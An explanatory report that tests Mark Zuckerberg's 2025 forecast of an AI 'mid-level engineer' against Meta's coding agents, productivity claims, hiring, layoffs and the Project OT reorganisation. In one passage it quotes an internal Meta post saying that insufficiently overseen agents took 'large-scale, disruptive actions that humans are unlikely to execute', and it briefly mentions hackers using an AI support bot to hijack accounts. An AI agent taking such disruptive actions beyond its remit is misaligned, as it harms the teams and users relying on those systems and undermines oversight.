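# Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that AI would do a mid-level engineer's work in 2025

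## What Zuckerberg said and what would make it true

Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops Llama, a family of large language models (AI systems that generate text and computer code). In January 2025 he predicted that Meta and its rivals would probably have, within the year, an AI that could work as a sort of mid-level software engineer. He repeated the idea to investors later that month in different words, and in April 2025 he added two forecasts about how much of Meta's AI development would soon be done by AI. The last of his deadlines passed at the end of October 2026.

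Whether he was right depends largely on which of his statements you check. His wording varied, and news reports often made his predictions sound broader or harsher than they were.

### The Joe Rogan interview

The first statement came in an episode of the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* published on 10 January 2025. Rogan was describing the fear that a sentient AI would make people obsolete, and remarked that AI had already learned to code. Zuckerberg answered that "probably in 2025" Meta, "as well as the other companies that are basically working on this", would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" that could write code. Speak's *#2255*, an unedited machine transcript, matches the cleaner text in Nolan's *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks* (2025) on these points. Nolan's article appeared two weeks after the episode.

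Zuckerberg qualified the claim in the rest of his answer. He said such an AI would be "really expensive to run" at first and would become more efficient later. Then, "over time", a lot of the code in Meta's apps and in its AI would come from "AI engineers instead of people engineers". He gave no date for that stage, and said he thought the technology would "augment the people working on it". When Rogan asked about lost jobs, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know, but guessed that AI would probably create more creative jobs. He compared the change to the one in farming, saying that most people once farmed and only about 2% do now, while everyone else moved into other work or took more leisure.

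The part of Zuckerberg's prediction with a deadline covers only what Meta and other companies would *have* in 2025. He hedged both the likelihood ("probably") and the AI's likeness to a human engineer ("sort of"), and he did not mention replacing anyone in that sentence.

Many headlines said that AI would replace engineers. A day later, The Express Tribune in Pakistan ran the story as *Zuckerberg announces Meta plans to replace mid-Level engineers with AIs this year* (2025). Republic World's *AI To Replace Human Coders?* (2025) reported that he had warned of replacement by 2025. It also said he had revealed that Meta's AI was already reaching mid-level ability, when he had only predicted that it would. The trade press was only a little more careful. ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development?* (2025) said he had "hinted" that Meta could begin replacing engineers as early as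 that year, and Entrepreneur (2025) described an AI, likely to arrive in 2025, "that can replace mid-level engineers at the company". Both printed the actual quotation directly below the paraphrase.

Zuckerberg did use the phrase "instead of people engineers", but he was describing the later stage, which he did not date, and the headlines moved it into 2025. The headlines also reflect a reasonable inference that a company with an AI able to do a mid-level engineer's job would have a motive to employ fewer mid-level engineers. But that inference is about what Meta would choose to do, and Zuckerberg had just said he expected the AI to add to what people could do.

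### What he told investors

On 24 January 2025, Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that Meta was building an "AI engineer". By Nolan's account of the post, it would start contributing code to the company's research and development. This is the clearest early sign that he intended Meta to use the AI engineer as well as have it. But "start contributing" is a low bar, and Nolan reported no target for how much code it would contribute.

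Five days later, in prepared remarks to financial analysts, he said he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build an AI engineering agent" with "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer" (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2025). He said this could be one of the most important innovations in history. He thought the first company to build such an agent would gain a meaningful advantage by using it to advance its own AI research.

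In this version, "possible to build" is a weaker claim than "have" in the Rogan interview, because something can become possible to build in December without anyone having built it. But "a good mid-level engineer" with problem-solving ability is a higher standard than "a sort of mid-level engineer" that can write code.

Zuckerberg narrowed the claim further in the question session. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked what new products Llama 4 and Meta's AI assistant might bring during 2025, and Zuckerberg brought up the AI engineer himself. He did not expect it to become an external product anytime soon, because the goal was to speed up Meta's own research and development. He also did not think that in 2025 people would see "an AI engineer that is extremely widely deployed, changing all of development". He thought 2025 would be when the technology "really starts to become possible",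 laying the groundwork for "a much more dramatic change in '26 and beyond".

Executives have reason to be cautious on such calls, and Meta's director of investor relations had opened this one with the usual warning that results might differ materially from forward-looking remarks. But the qualification came nineteen days after the Rogan episode and eleven months before the deadline, so it was not an after-the-fact excuse. Given that qualification, it would be unfair to call Zuckerberg wrong just because AI engineers had not taken over Meta by December 2025. Whether Meta would be using an AI engineer at all by then is a separate question, which the qualification doesn't settle. The headlines about AI replacing engineers are also hard to reconcile with the same call, on which Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts to expect further growth in technical staff.

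### Two forecasts in April 2025

Zuckerberg next spoke on the subject on 29 April 2025 at LlamaCon, Meta's first developer conference on generative AI, where he asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing. Nadella said "maybe 20, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories (GeekWire, 2025).

That figure became the obvious comparison for Meta, but it is imprecise. GeekWire quotes Nadella as referring to the repositories "and some of our projects", while the transcript attached to The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025) has "in some of our projects", which could limit the figure to certain projects. He also described the code as "written by software" and did not explain how Microsoft counted it. Crouse's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2025) reports that he also said AI was making more progress in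 Python than in C++, so an average would hide large differences between languages.

Nadella then asked Zuckerberg the same question about Meta. Zuckerberg did not know the figure "off the top of his head", according to Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025). He predicted instead that AI would probably be doing "maybe half the development" within a year, and that its share would rise after that.

Zuckerberg's forecast that AI would do half of "the development" could refer to Llama or to all of Meta's software, but the Llama reading is much better supported. In the transcript of the Manila Times's clip, he said immediately before the forecast that the big project was building an AI engineer "to advance the Llama development itself", and "the development" in his next sentence most naturally refers back to that. GeekWire also tied the forecast to Llama, as did Buntz (2025) in *Microsoft CEO says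 AI now writes up to 30% of company code*. The one point in favour of the wider reading is that Nadella had asked about Meta as a whole. The Manila Times captioned its clip as a prediction about Meta's software development in general. Mauran, in *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026*, found it unclear which he meant, although the headline applied the forecast to the whole company. On the Llama reading, AI had to be doing half of Llama's development by 29 April 2026.

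The fourth statement comes from an episode of the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that was also out by 29 April. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had put to Zuckerberg the view, common at other AI companies, that automating software engineering would set off an explosive acceleration of AI research. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling" and said that Meta was working on several coding agents for its own use. It wanted an agent that "advances Llama research specifically", rather than a general tool for developers. He guessed that sometime in the next 12 to 18 months AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts", and specified that he did not mean autocomplete.

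The window therefore ran from the end of April 2026 to the end of October 2026, and the scope was again Llama. Patel titled the interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, which widened the claim from Llama research to the whole company and dropped both the "guess" and the earlier end of the range. Meta's programmers also maintain Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the advertising system, and an agent built for Llama research might do most of the work there but little on those other products.

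Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) repeated the wider version and accused him of moving the goal posts. It said that in January he had described AI able to replace most programmers as within reach, and that he now did not expect the same systems before mid-2026. This conflates two forecasts. The January forecast was about when a capable AI would exist, and the April one was about when it would be writing more than half of a body of code, which would normally come later. He also did not withdraw the January forecast. Towards the end of the interview, Patel reminded him of having talked about models "being mid-level software engineers by the end of the year", and Zuckerberg answered the question without disputing this.

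He also gave Patel two reasons to doubt that such an AI would change everything at once. Meta's advertising team already had more good ideas for experiments than it had the computing power or users to test, so an AI that produced more ideas would add nothing until its ideas were better than the best human ones. He also expected AI, for the foreseeable future, to bring "more demand for people doing work, not less". His example was telephone customer support, which Meta had never offered because staffing it might cost $10 billion or $20 billion a year. If AI handled 90% of the calls, the service might become affordable, and Meta would probably hire more support staff. The economics are open to doubt, but the expectation is hard to reconcile with a plan to cut engineers. At LlamaCon he had similarly described each engineer as something like a "tech lead" with, in Mauran's report, a "little army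 of agents".

### What a mid-level engineer does

Zuckerberg never tied "mid-level" to a grade, but Meta has one that fits. Its ladder for engineers who do not manage people runs from E3, for new graduates, to E10, and the mid-level grade is E4, according to Ahmad, in *Meta Software Engineer Levels Explained*, a guide from a firm that trains people for technical interviews. The difference between neighbouring grades lies mainly in how much an engineer can take on without help:

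- An E3, with up to two years' experience, writes code for individual tasks under some guidance.
- An E4, usually with two to five years, delivers complete features, writes the technical specifications for them, works with other teams, and reviews colleagues' code. This engineer needs very little day-to-day direction.
- An E5, or senior engineer, owns a whole problem area, sets its technical direction and drives the work of others.

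A mid-level engineer (E4) is past the entry grade (E3) and completes defined pieces of work with little supervision, but does not set direction for a team. Writing a correct function on request is E3 work at best. The E4 standard is demanding for an AI because it requires taking a feature from a description to finished code and noticing what the description left out.

Some of an E4's job is not programming, such as negotiating with other teams and mentoring junior colleagues. Zuckerberg predicted "a sort of" engineer "that can write code", which need not do those things. A fair test is whether the AI could do a mid-level engineer's programming and problem-solving with similar independence. The test should exclude cost, because Zuckerberg said from the start that the AI would be expensive. For scale, Ahmad puts an E4's total pay in the United States at roughly $200,000 to $300,000 a year.

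### Autocomplete and coding agents

Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. The programmer decides what to build, accepts or rejects each suggestion, and finds the mistakes. A coding agent starts from a goal, then edits files, runs tests, reads the errors and corrects its own work over many steps. A person may look at the result only at the end. Zuckerberg made the same distinction to Patel. He said existing tools could complete a section of code that someone had begun, but he had in mind a system that takes a goal, runs tests and finds problems. It would also write "higher quality code than the average very good person on the team", a stricter condition than anything he had said in January.

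A high AI-written share, the fraction of code that a company credits to AI, is good evidence for Zuckerberg's predictions only where agents, rather than autocomplete, did the work. The share also depends on whether the company counts lines, whole code changes (sets of edits submitted together for review), or any work in which AI assisted. Buntz cites figures from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for storing and sharing code, showing that programmers using its Copilot assistant were accepting AI suggestions for 46% of their lines as early as February 2023, and for 61% in the language Java. By that measure, autocomplete alone was producing close to half of these programmers' code two years before Zuckerberg forecast "maybe half", and nobody thought Copilot was a mid-level engineer then.

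### Three readings and how to score them

The January prediction can be read in three ways. On the *capability reading*, an AI able to do a mid-level engineer's programming would exist by the end of 2025. On the *deployment reading*, Meta would be using such an AI for ordinary engineering work by then. On the *replacement reading*, Meta would need fewer mid-level engineers in 2025.

The capability reading is closest to his words, but it has a loose and a strict form. The loose form requires only that some company had such an AI. The strict form requires that Meta had one too, because he said "we at Meta, as well as the other companies", and he presumably meant one that Meta had built, since he was speaking of companies "working on this". The Facebook post of 24 January supports the deployment reading, within the limit he set on the earnings call. The replacement reading comes mostly from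 the headlines, but it is still worth scoring because it is the version many people heard.

In the table, a code change has "landed" once it has become part of the company's code.

| Statement | Reading | Deadline | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Rogan, 10 January 2025 | Capability | 31 December 2025 | An AI completes feature-sized programming work with little supervision, at a quality reviewers accept; on the strict form, Meta has built one | The best agents still fail most such work or need step-by-step direction |
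| Same | Deployment | 31 December 2025 | Agents regularly land code changes in Meta's ordinary engineering | Meta's engineers have only autocomplete, or agents remain in small trials |
| Same | Replacement | 31 December 2025 | Meta employs or hires fewer mid-level engineers because AI does their work | Their numbers hold steady or grow, or fall for other reasons |
| Same, on AI building much of the code in Meta's apps | Long-term forecast | None ("over time") | Agents write a large part of the apps' code | Nothing yet, for want of a date |
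| Earnings call, 29 January 2025 | An agent at the level of a good mid-level engineer becomes possible to build, without extremely wide deployment | 31 December 2025 | Some company demonstrates such an agent, while most development goes on as before | No such agent appears, or agents transform all development within the year |
| Same, on "'26 and beyond" | A much more dramatic change follows | From 2026, with no end date | Agents take over a large part of development during 2026 | Development in 2026 looks much as it did in 2025 |
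| LlamaCon, 29 April 2025 | AI does about half of Llama development (wider reading: half of Meta's) | 29 April 2026 | Meta's figures for Llama work, with a stated way of counting, show about half | The share is well below half, or reaches half only by counting autocomplete |
| *Dwarkesh Podcast*, April 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Llama research (wider reading: most of Meta's code) | End of April to end of October 2026 | Agents write more than half of that code | People still write most of it, or autocomplete makes up the majority |

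## Checking the claim against the coding tools Meta used

When Zuckerberg made his January 2025 prediction, Meta's engineers already had an AI assistant, but it mainly helped people who were writing the code themselves. On Meta's earnings call that month, Susan Li said the assistant was helping engineers write code more quickly. Meta also wanted it to "begin generating code changes", and the two uses she named, automating updates to tools and improving the quality of existing code, are both maintenance work.

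At least one part of Meta was ahead of that plan. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) reports that WhatsApp's engineers had been merging AI-generated code changes since late 2023. That paper and another by Meta staff are the best evidence on the deployment reading of the prediction, because both report how often human reviewers accepted the AI's work.

### An agent that repairs failing tests

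The earlier paper covers the Engineering Agent, which repairs code that has stopped passing its automated tests. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. A test fails in code that has already landed. A conventional rule-based program records the error, looks for the code change that caused it, and assigns the problem to an engineer.
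2. The agent, which runs on Llama, starts work in the background. It has 15 tools for tasks such as reading files, searching Meta's code, making edits and running tests. After each action it receives the result and chooses the next one.
3. For each edit, a second Llama model, which Meta trained further for this purpose, writes the new code. Static analysis tools, which look for errors without running the program, then check it, and the agent can rerun the failing test.
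4. Once the test passes, another Llama-based model judges whether a Meta engineer would find the fix acceptable. Meta's ordinary build-and-test system checks whether the fix has broken anything else.
5. The team that owns the test reviews the fix, with a log of the agent's steps attached, and accepts, modifies or rejects it.

This is a coding agent in the sense Zuckerberg described to Patel. On 123 past test failures, its solve rate rose from 28.5% with no feedback on its edits to 42.3% when it could use the results of static analysis and test runs to correct them.

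Between February and April 2025 the agent published 1,589 fixes for live test failures. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and landed 405, which is 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed. The agent published only fixes that had passed the automated checks, so the share of all attempted repairs that landed must have been lower. But some rejections had little to do with the agent's ability. Of 100 reviewers' comments that Maddila and colleagues examined, 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed at random. Another 19 came from engineers who found a partly correct fix useful as a starting point.

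The AI judge was a weak filter. Engineers had labelled 244 of the agent's patches by hand, 187 of them as unacceptable. The judge caught 72 of those 187 and wrongly rejected 11 of the 57 good ones. It would have passed the other 115 bad patches to the next check, so human review was essential.

Repairing a failing test is an unusually well-defined part of a mid-level engineer's job, because the test shows what is wrong and rerunning it shows whether the symptom has gone. The agent had more trouble with what the test didn't cover. Eleven of the comments concerned its poor understanding of Meta's live systems, and one reviewer pointed out that a fix would have removed a setting still in use. Also, only 405 fixes landed in three months, at a company with more than 74,000 employees.

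### WhatsCode and larger tasks

WhatsCode, WhatsApp's system, began with narrower jobs and moved towards larger ones. In 2023 it matched privacy requirements to automated checks. In 2024 it fixed warnings from linters, programs that flag suspect or badly styled code, and engineers added more than 1,000 of these fixes to the codebase. At that stage programmers set every step in advance and the AI only rewrote short passages of code, so WhatsCode was not yet a coding agent.

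The agentic version reached WhatsApp's engineers in the second quarter of 2025. It plans a task, splits it into steps, gathers information from Meta's code and documents, edits files and runs tests. It can also revise and resubmit its work when a reviewer asks for changes. Mao and colleagues say it has an "early ability" to break small and medium-sized features into steps and work on them over several weeks. Of the abilities described in the two papers, this is the closest to the work of an E4, Meta's mid-level grade.

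About 20% of WhatsApp's engineers used the system in a given week. Over three months it assisted with 141 code changes for features and 343 for tests. Over six months it produced 711 changes that moved existing code onto particular software frameworks. WhatsApp accepted more than 3,000 of the system's changes over 25 months, most of them from the agentic period.

Acceptance rates for the 2024 lint fixes ran from 9% to 100% depending on the type of warning, but these rates are hard to interpret. In one campaign, WhatsCode generated 632 changes to replace an unsafe piece of software in WhatsApp's server code. Engineers accepted 252 unchanged, took over and edited 312, and abandoned 68. Mao and colleagues list an acceptance rate of 83%, which leaves out duplicates and every change that a person edited. Of all 632 changes, 40% went into the code unedited, and 89% went in with or without edits.

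By the autumn of 2025, agents were regularly landing changes in WhatsApp's ordinary engineering, which is most of what the deployment reading requires. The papers give much less support for the "mid-level" part. Mao and colleagues say the system "assisted" with features, but that word doesn't show how much of each one a person designed or wrote. Across the project, people substantially revised the AI's output in about 40% of cases. WhatsApp also picked tasks that suited AI, and the authors, who built the system, acknowledge that this may make it look more effective than it would be on tasks chosen at random. They report that AI-generated and human-written code had equivalent bug rates, but don't give the figures.

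The two systems also used different companies' AI, which matters for the strict form of the capability reading. The Engineering Agent ran on Meta's own Llama, while the agentic version of WhatsCode could use a choice of models from outside vendors that the paper doesn't name. Meta had built the system around the model, but relied at least partly on other companies' AI for its more ambitious work.

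### Output per engineer

Four weeks after the January prediction's deadline, Li said on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that output per engineer across the company had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025. Most of the growth came from the adoption of agentic coding, which "saw a big jump" in the fourth quarter. Output among the heaviest users of AI coding tools had risen 80% in a year.

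Li's statement is the strongest evidence that Meta was using agents well beyond WhatsApp before the deadline. It is weaker evidence of how much the agents achieved, because Li did not define "output". If Meta was counting code changes, an agent that split its work into many small changes would raise the number without anyone getting more done. The 80% figure may also overstate the tools' effect, because the engineers who adopt new tools most eagerly might have increased their output fastest anyway.

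Zuckerberg told analysts on the same call that "we're starting to see agents really work". That fits the cautious forecast he had given them a year earlier, but he probably wouldn't have said it if AI had already been doing a mid-level engineer's job for months.

The 30% figure can't be converted into an AI-written share either. If an engineer writes as much by hand as before and an agent adds 30% on top, the agent's share is 30 out of 130, or 23%. Another engineer might have an agent write nearly all the code, spend the time saved on checking it, and also end up with 30% more output. The AI-written share could then be above 90%.

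### How much of the code AI wrote

The April 2025 forecasts were about the share of code written by AI in Llama development and research. No measurement of that share appears to be public for either the April 2026 or the October 2026 deadline. Meta also rebuilt its AI programme during 2025, so it is no longer obvious which teams' code should count.

Most of the public numbers are targets. Daily AI News describes goals for some Meta engineers to produce 50% to 80% of their code with AI assistance. Another reported target was for 65% of engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026.

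A target shows what managers wanted, and the engineers may have missed it. It can also distort the result, because people whose managers are watching the number have a reason to use AI for work that didn't need it, or to label a change as AI-assisted with little justification.

Even if Meta hit the second target, its engineers might write only about 49% of their code with AI. That is 65% of 75%, the minimum if all engineers write equal amounts and the 35% outside the target use no AI. The real figure would probably be higher, since those engineers would use AI for something.

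The larger difficulty is that code written with AI includes changes that an engineer mostly typed, accepting a few suggestions. Only code that agents write counts towards Zuckerberg's forecast to Patel.

An invented example shows how far the counting rule can move the result. Suppose a team lands ten code changes in a week, 1,000 lines in all:

| How the team wrote the changes | Changes | Lines | Lines from AI |
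|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wrote them from start to finish | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Engineers wrote them with autocomplete | 6 | 300 | 100 |
| Engineers wrote them without AI | 2 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 | 600 |

The share is 60% if the company counts lines that came from AI, 20% if it counts changes that an agent wrote from start to finish, and 80% if it counts every change in which AI assisted. AI therefore wrote "most" of the code under the first and third rules, but not under the second. If autocomplete is left out, as Zuckerberg did, agents wrote 500 of the 1,000 lines, which would be enough for his "maybe half" but just short of "most".

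### Many more code changes, somewhat more features

In August 2026, Reuters published an investigation of Project OT, Meta's plan to reorganise around AI agents and smaller teams. The article, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, reported that internal data suggested agents were failing to deliver the productivity gains Meta had hoped for.

According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in a June 2026 post that code changes to the company's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%. Major technical and security incidents, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40%, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%. Meta declined to comment on the data.

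Over a year, the number of code changes rose 220% and the number of features rose 36%, so there were 2.35 times as many code changes per feature as before. By this calculation, most of the extra code did not become extra features.

But the two counts may cover different work, since the first is for internal platforms and infrastructure and the second is for what users received. A change that makes a database cheaper to run can be very valuable without ever appearing as a feature. Code changes also vary in size, so a team that splits the same work into smaller changes will report more of them. Some of the new infrastructure code might also support features that Meta had not yet released by June. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much of the agents' work Meta wasted, though it is a reason to distrust code volume as a measure of progress.

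The same post allows a rough estimate of how much of this code involved AI. If engineers were making no more changes without AI than a year earlier, AI helped with at least 220 of every 320 changes, or 69%. That assumption may be wrong, and the estimate counts AI-assisted changes in infrastructure, so it can't replace the missing figure on Llama.

Incidents rose 40% while code changes rose 220%, so if the two counts cover the same systems, incidents per code change fell by about 56%. But the total time spent dealing with incidents rose 70%, so each one took about 21% more time on average.

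The reorganisation is an alternative explanation. Orosz reports in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, that Meta moved 20% to 30% of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to AI training work around the time of the May 2026 layoffs. Some teams lost the people who knew their systems best. Both changes would slow the release of features and make incidents harder to resolve, however good the agents were.

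Staff shortages in May can't explain the earlier warnings, however. Infrastructure teams were already raising concerns in March about the growth in AI-generated code, according to TechSpot's summary of the Reuters investigation. An internal post in April said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". This matters for the mid-level standard, since companies let mid-level engineers work with little supervision partly because they trust them not to do such things. News reports also mentioned hackers who used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts in June, but that bot was a customer service tool, so the incident is weak evidence about agents that write code.

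A 36% rise in features would still be a substantial gain if AI was responsible for much of it. It is close to the 30% rise in output per engineer that Li had reported, although the two figures cover different periods and may measure different things. But Zuckerberg told staff in July 2026 that agents had not advanced as quickly as he expected.

### Forum, the favourable case

Meta's best example of agents doing feature work came later still. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, October 2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, describes how a small team built Forum, a standalone app for Facebook groups, from scratch. An engineer sets a goal, and the agent plans the work, writes the code, builds the app, tests it and corrects its mistakes. The engineer watches and steps in if the agent goes off course. A task counts as complete only after passing automated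 tests and visual checks. Other agents use the live app as a person would and report anything that has stopped working.

The team judged its success by the number of changes that built correctly, passed their tests and passed review, rather than by the volume of code. This avoids the main weakness of the 220% figure. An engineer still approved everything that shipped, but this doesn't count against the agents, because Meta's human engineers also have their code reviewed.

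Forum shows agents doing much of what an E4 does, on a product with real users. The conditions were favourable, though, because the team had no old code to work around and adapted its codebase and tools to suit the agents. Guo and colleagues say the hands-off arrangement is still a target, because some stages needed an engineer in every cycle.

They also report that agents failed on ambiguities that an engineer might have resolved by intuition, so people had to break the work down and specify it precisely beforehand. At Meta, writing the specification for a feature is part of a mid-level engineer's job. Ten months after the deadline in the January prediction, the engineers on Meta's showcase project were still doing much of the specification work themselves.

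## Checking the claim against Meta's hiring and layoffs

If Zuckerberg meant that AI would replace mid-level engineers, Meta would need fewer of them in 2025, so staffing figures test that interpretation directly. They are much weaker evidence of whether Meta deployed AI to do such work, since a company can use coding agents every day without changing how many people it employs. Zuckerberg did not predict layoffs on Joe Rogan's podcast, so a year without them wouldn't contradict him.

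Layoffs can mislead too, because a company may cut jobs to pay for data centres, whatever its AI can do. It may also hire more engineers if AI makes each one so productive that projects once too expensive become worthwhile. If the 30% rise in output per engineer that Meta announced for 2025 measured useful work, Meta could have matched its earlier output with 23% fewer engineers, or kept everyone and built 30% more. The choice depends on how much more Meta wanted to build, which has little to do with how good the AI is.

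### Growth in 2025

Meta (2025) reported 74,067 employees at the end of 2024, 10% more than a year earlier. In 2025, it planned to add technical staff in areas including infrastructure, generative AI and Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division. Because of this hiring, it expected pay to be the second-largest cause of rising costs that year, after infrastructure.

In February 2025 Meta dismissed about 5% of its staff, or roughly 3,700 people, for low performance. Meta (2026) reported 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, 6% more than a year earlier. To grow that much despite the dismissals, it must have hired at least 8,500 people, and more if anyone resigned. These totals don't show whether it refilled the same posts.

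Over the summer Zuckerberg recruited for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. Meta hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, with some offers reaching $100 million in total pay, and then froze hiring in the division in August, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by CFO Dive. In the autumn it cut roughly 600 jobs there. Total headcount was still 8% higher than a year before, according to Condia's *Meta's $51B Q3 report signals major talent restructure ahead*. The recruiting and the cuts provide little evidence about mid-level engineers, because mid-level engineers don't get $100 million offers and 600 jobs were less than 1% of Meta's workforce.

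Meta was still planning to grow in October 2025, when it told investors that it would "add technical talent in priority areas" during 2026, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

No public data break down Meta's engineers by grade, so the number of E4s could have fallen while the total rose. Headcount growth slowed from 10% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, and AI might have reduced the need for new hires. But the faster growth of 2024 followed cuts of about a quarter of the staff in 2022 and 2023, so some slowing was likely anyway. On the available evidence, Zuckerberg's prediction was wrong for 2025 if it meant that AI would replace engineers, because Meta ended the year with more people and was not claiming that AI had reduced its need for engineers.

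### Project OT

In January 2026, just after the prediction's deadline, Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT at their annual retreat in Hawaii. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise it. The executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, according to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. One human resources executive projected that the layoffs would be at least as large as those of 2022 and 2023.

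The executives borrowed part of the design from AI startups in Asia. "Pods" of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20, and engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder". Each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people, with fewer managers in between. The Next Web reported that at least 11 units had adopted pods by June. Zuckerberg had described something similar at LlamaCon, where he pictured engineers each leading a little army of agents, but he had not said there would be fewer engineers.

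Meta carried out only part of the plan:

- **23 April 2026:** Meta told staff that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10%, on 20 May. It would also leave unfilled 6,000 open roles for which it had intended to hire, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026).
- **18 May:** Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, announced that 7,000 employees would move to new AI groups. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) quotes the memo as promising a "flatter" structure with "smaller teams".
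- **19 May:** That night, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second wave of cuts in November.
- **20 May:** The first layoffs went ahead.

Until that spring, Meta had wanted to fill 6,000 open roles, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already made much of its staff unnecessary in 2025.

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed but disputed that it had meant to dismiss 60% of its workforce. It called the project a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority work. The 60% figure applied to the most drastic scenarios for some teams, and several major units were outside the exercise. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that Meta also said the scenarios had always included redeploying people. Leaders dropped the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs. Orosz guesses that Meta had planned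 to lay off 30% to 40% of the whole company.

Meta moved nearly as many people to new roles as it laid off. One of the new groups, Applied AI and Engineering, had about 2,000 employees and around 50 workers per manager. It was to build AI tools with data from software that tracked how employees used their computers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some staff called the transfers a "Draft" and that Meta said those who joined would be safe from the layoffs. Other engineers had to write software puzzles as training data for AI, work that many of them described internally as rote. Meta therefore took these engineers off their old jobs partly to help build better agents, which doesn't show that agents were already doing those jobs.

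### Who lost their jobs in May

Business Insider found job titles for 4,665 of the people Meta laid off, mostly at its main offices in California and around Seattle. More than 1,400 were managers, and nearly half of those managed software engineers. Almost 1,000 were software engineers who did not manage anyone, according to a Chinese summary of the count, *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* (纯钧, 2026). The list also included 419 data scientists and 301 product managers, but fewer than 100 people in marketing.

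Non-managing engineers therefore made up about a fifth of the people on the list, a group that would include new graduates and senior engineers as well as E4s. Meta employs a great many engineers, so that share doesn't by itself show that the company singled them out. Orosz puts the layoffs at about 10% of engineers, the same rate as for the company as a whole. If Meta had been replacing engineers in particular with AI, their layoff rate should have been higher than other employees', unless AI was replacing those employees just as quickly.

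The large number of managers fits a different aim, which was to remove layers of management. Meta had been trying to do this since 2023, before anyone there was forecasting an AI engineer for 2025. AI may have strengthened the case, because executives expected small teams using AI agents to need less coordination, but a company can remove layers of management without AI.

### Were the layoffs about AI or about money?

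According to Bloomberg, Meta said the April cuts were meant to improve efficiency and offset heavy spending on AI. On an earnings call the same month, Susan Li said that Meta was using AI tools to raise productivity and was seeing the results in "the accelerating output from our engineers". SiliconANGLE (2026) connected her remark with the restructuring.

Meta did need money. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for buildings and equipment, fell to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it was negative $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta then expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital investment during the year. A large legal settlement also strained Meta's finances in the third quarter, so AI was not the only cause.

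But layoffs on this scale could pay for only a small part of the data centres. At $300,000 a year each, the top of Ahmad's range for an E4 in the United States, 8,000 people cost $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of the planned investment. Actual savings would differ, because senior staff earn more, many other employees earn less, and Meta has to pay severance. Even so, $2.4 billion a year is worth having when free cash flow is close to zero. Meta could plausibly have cut jobs to save money even if AI had replaced no one, but that wouldn't explain why Project OT was designed on the assumption that AI would let much smaller teams do the same work.

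That assumption was still largely a forecast. Meta experimented with "AI-native pods" in February, according to Orosz, so executives had seen some small teams at work before they announced the cuts. But they couldn't tell from a pilot whether teams across the company would cope at that size. The layoffs are therefore mainly evidence of what Meta's leaders expected from AI in early 2026, and poor evidence of what AI could do in December 2025.

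### The July town hall

Zuckerberg acknowledged at an internal meeting on 2 July 2026 that the forecast had gone wrong. According to Paul and Rozen, in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, he said that agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He also said that Meta's bets on its new structure had not paid off yet, that the reorganisation had not been as "clean" as it could have been, and that executives had misjudged the timing.

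He also said that in January and February his "top people" had worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. Executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

These remarks are weaker evidence against the 2025 prediction than they may seem. Zuckerberg was describing how fast agents had improved between roughly March and July 2026, and an AI could have reached the mid-level standard in December 2025 and then improved more slowly than he hoped. Still, Meta's plan depended on agents improving quickly, which suggests that in January they were not yet good enough to take over the work of the people Meta intended to remove.

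Weeks after the deadline, when Zuckerberg recalled what had made his executives so hopeful, he gave Claude Code, another company's product, as an example. This is relevant to the strict form of the capability reading, which requires Meta to have built such an AI itself.

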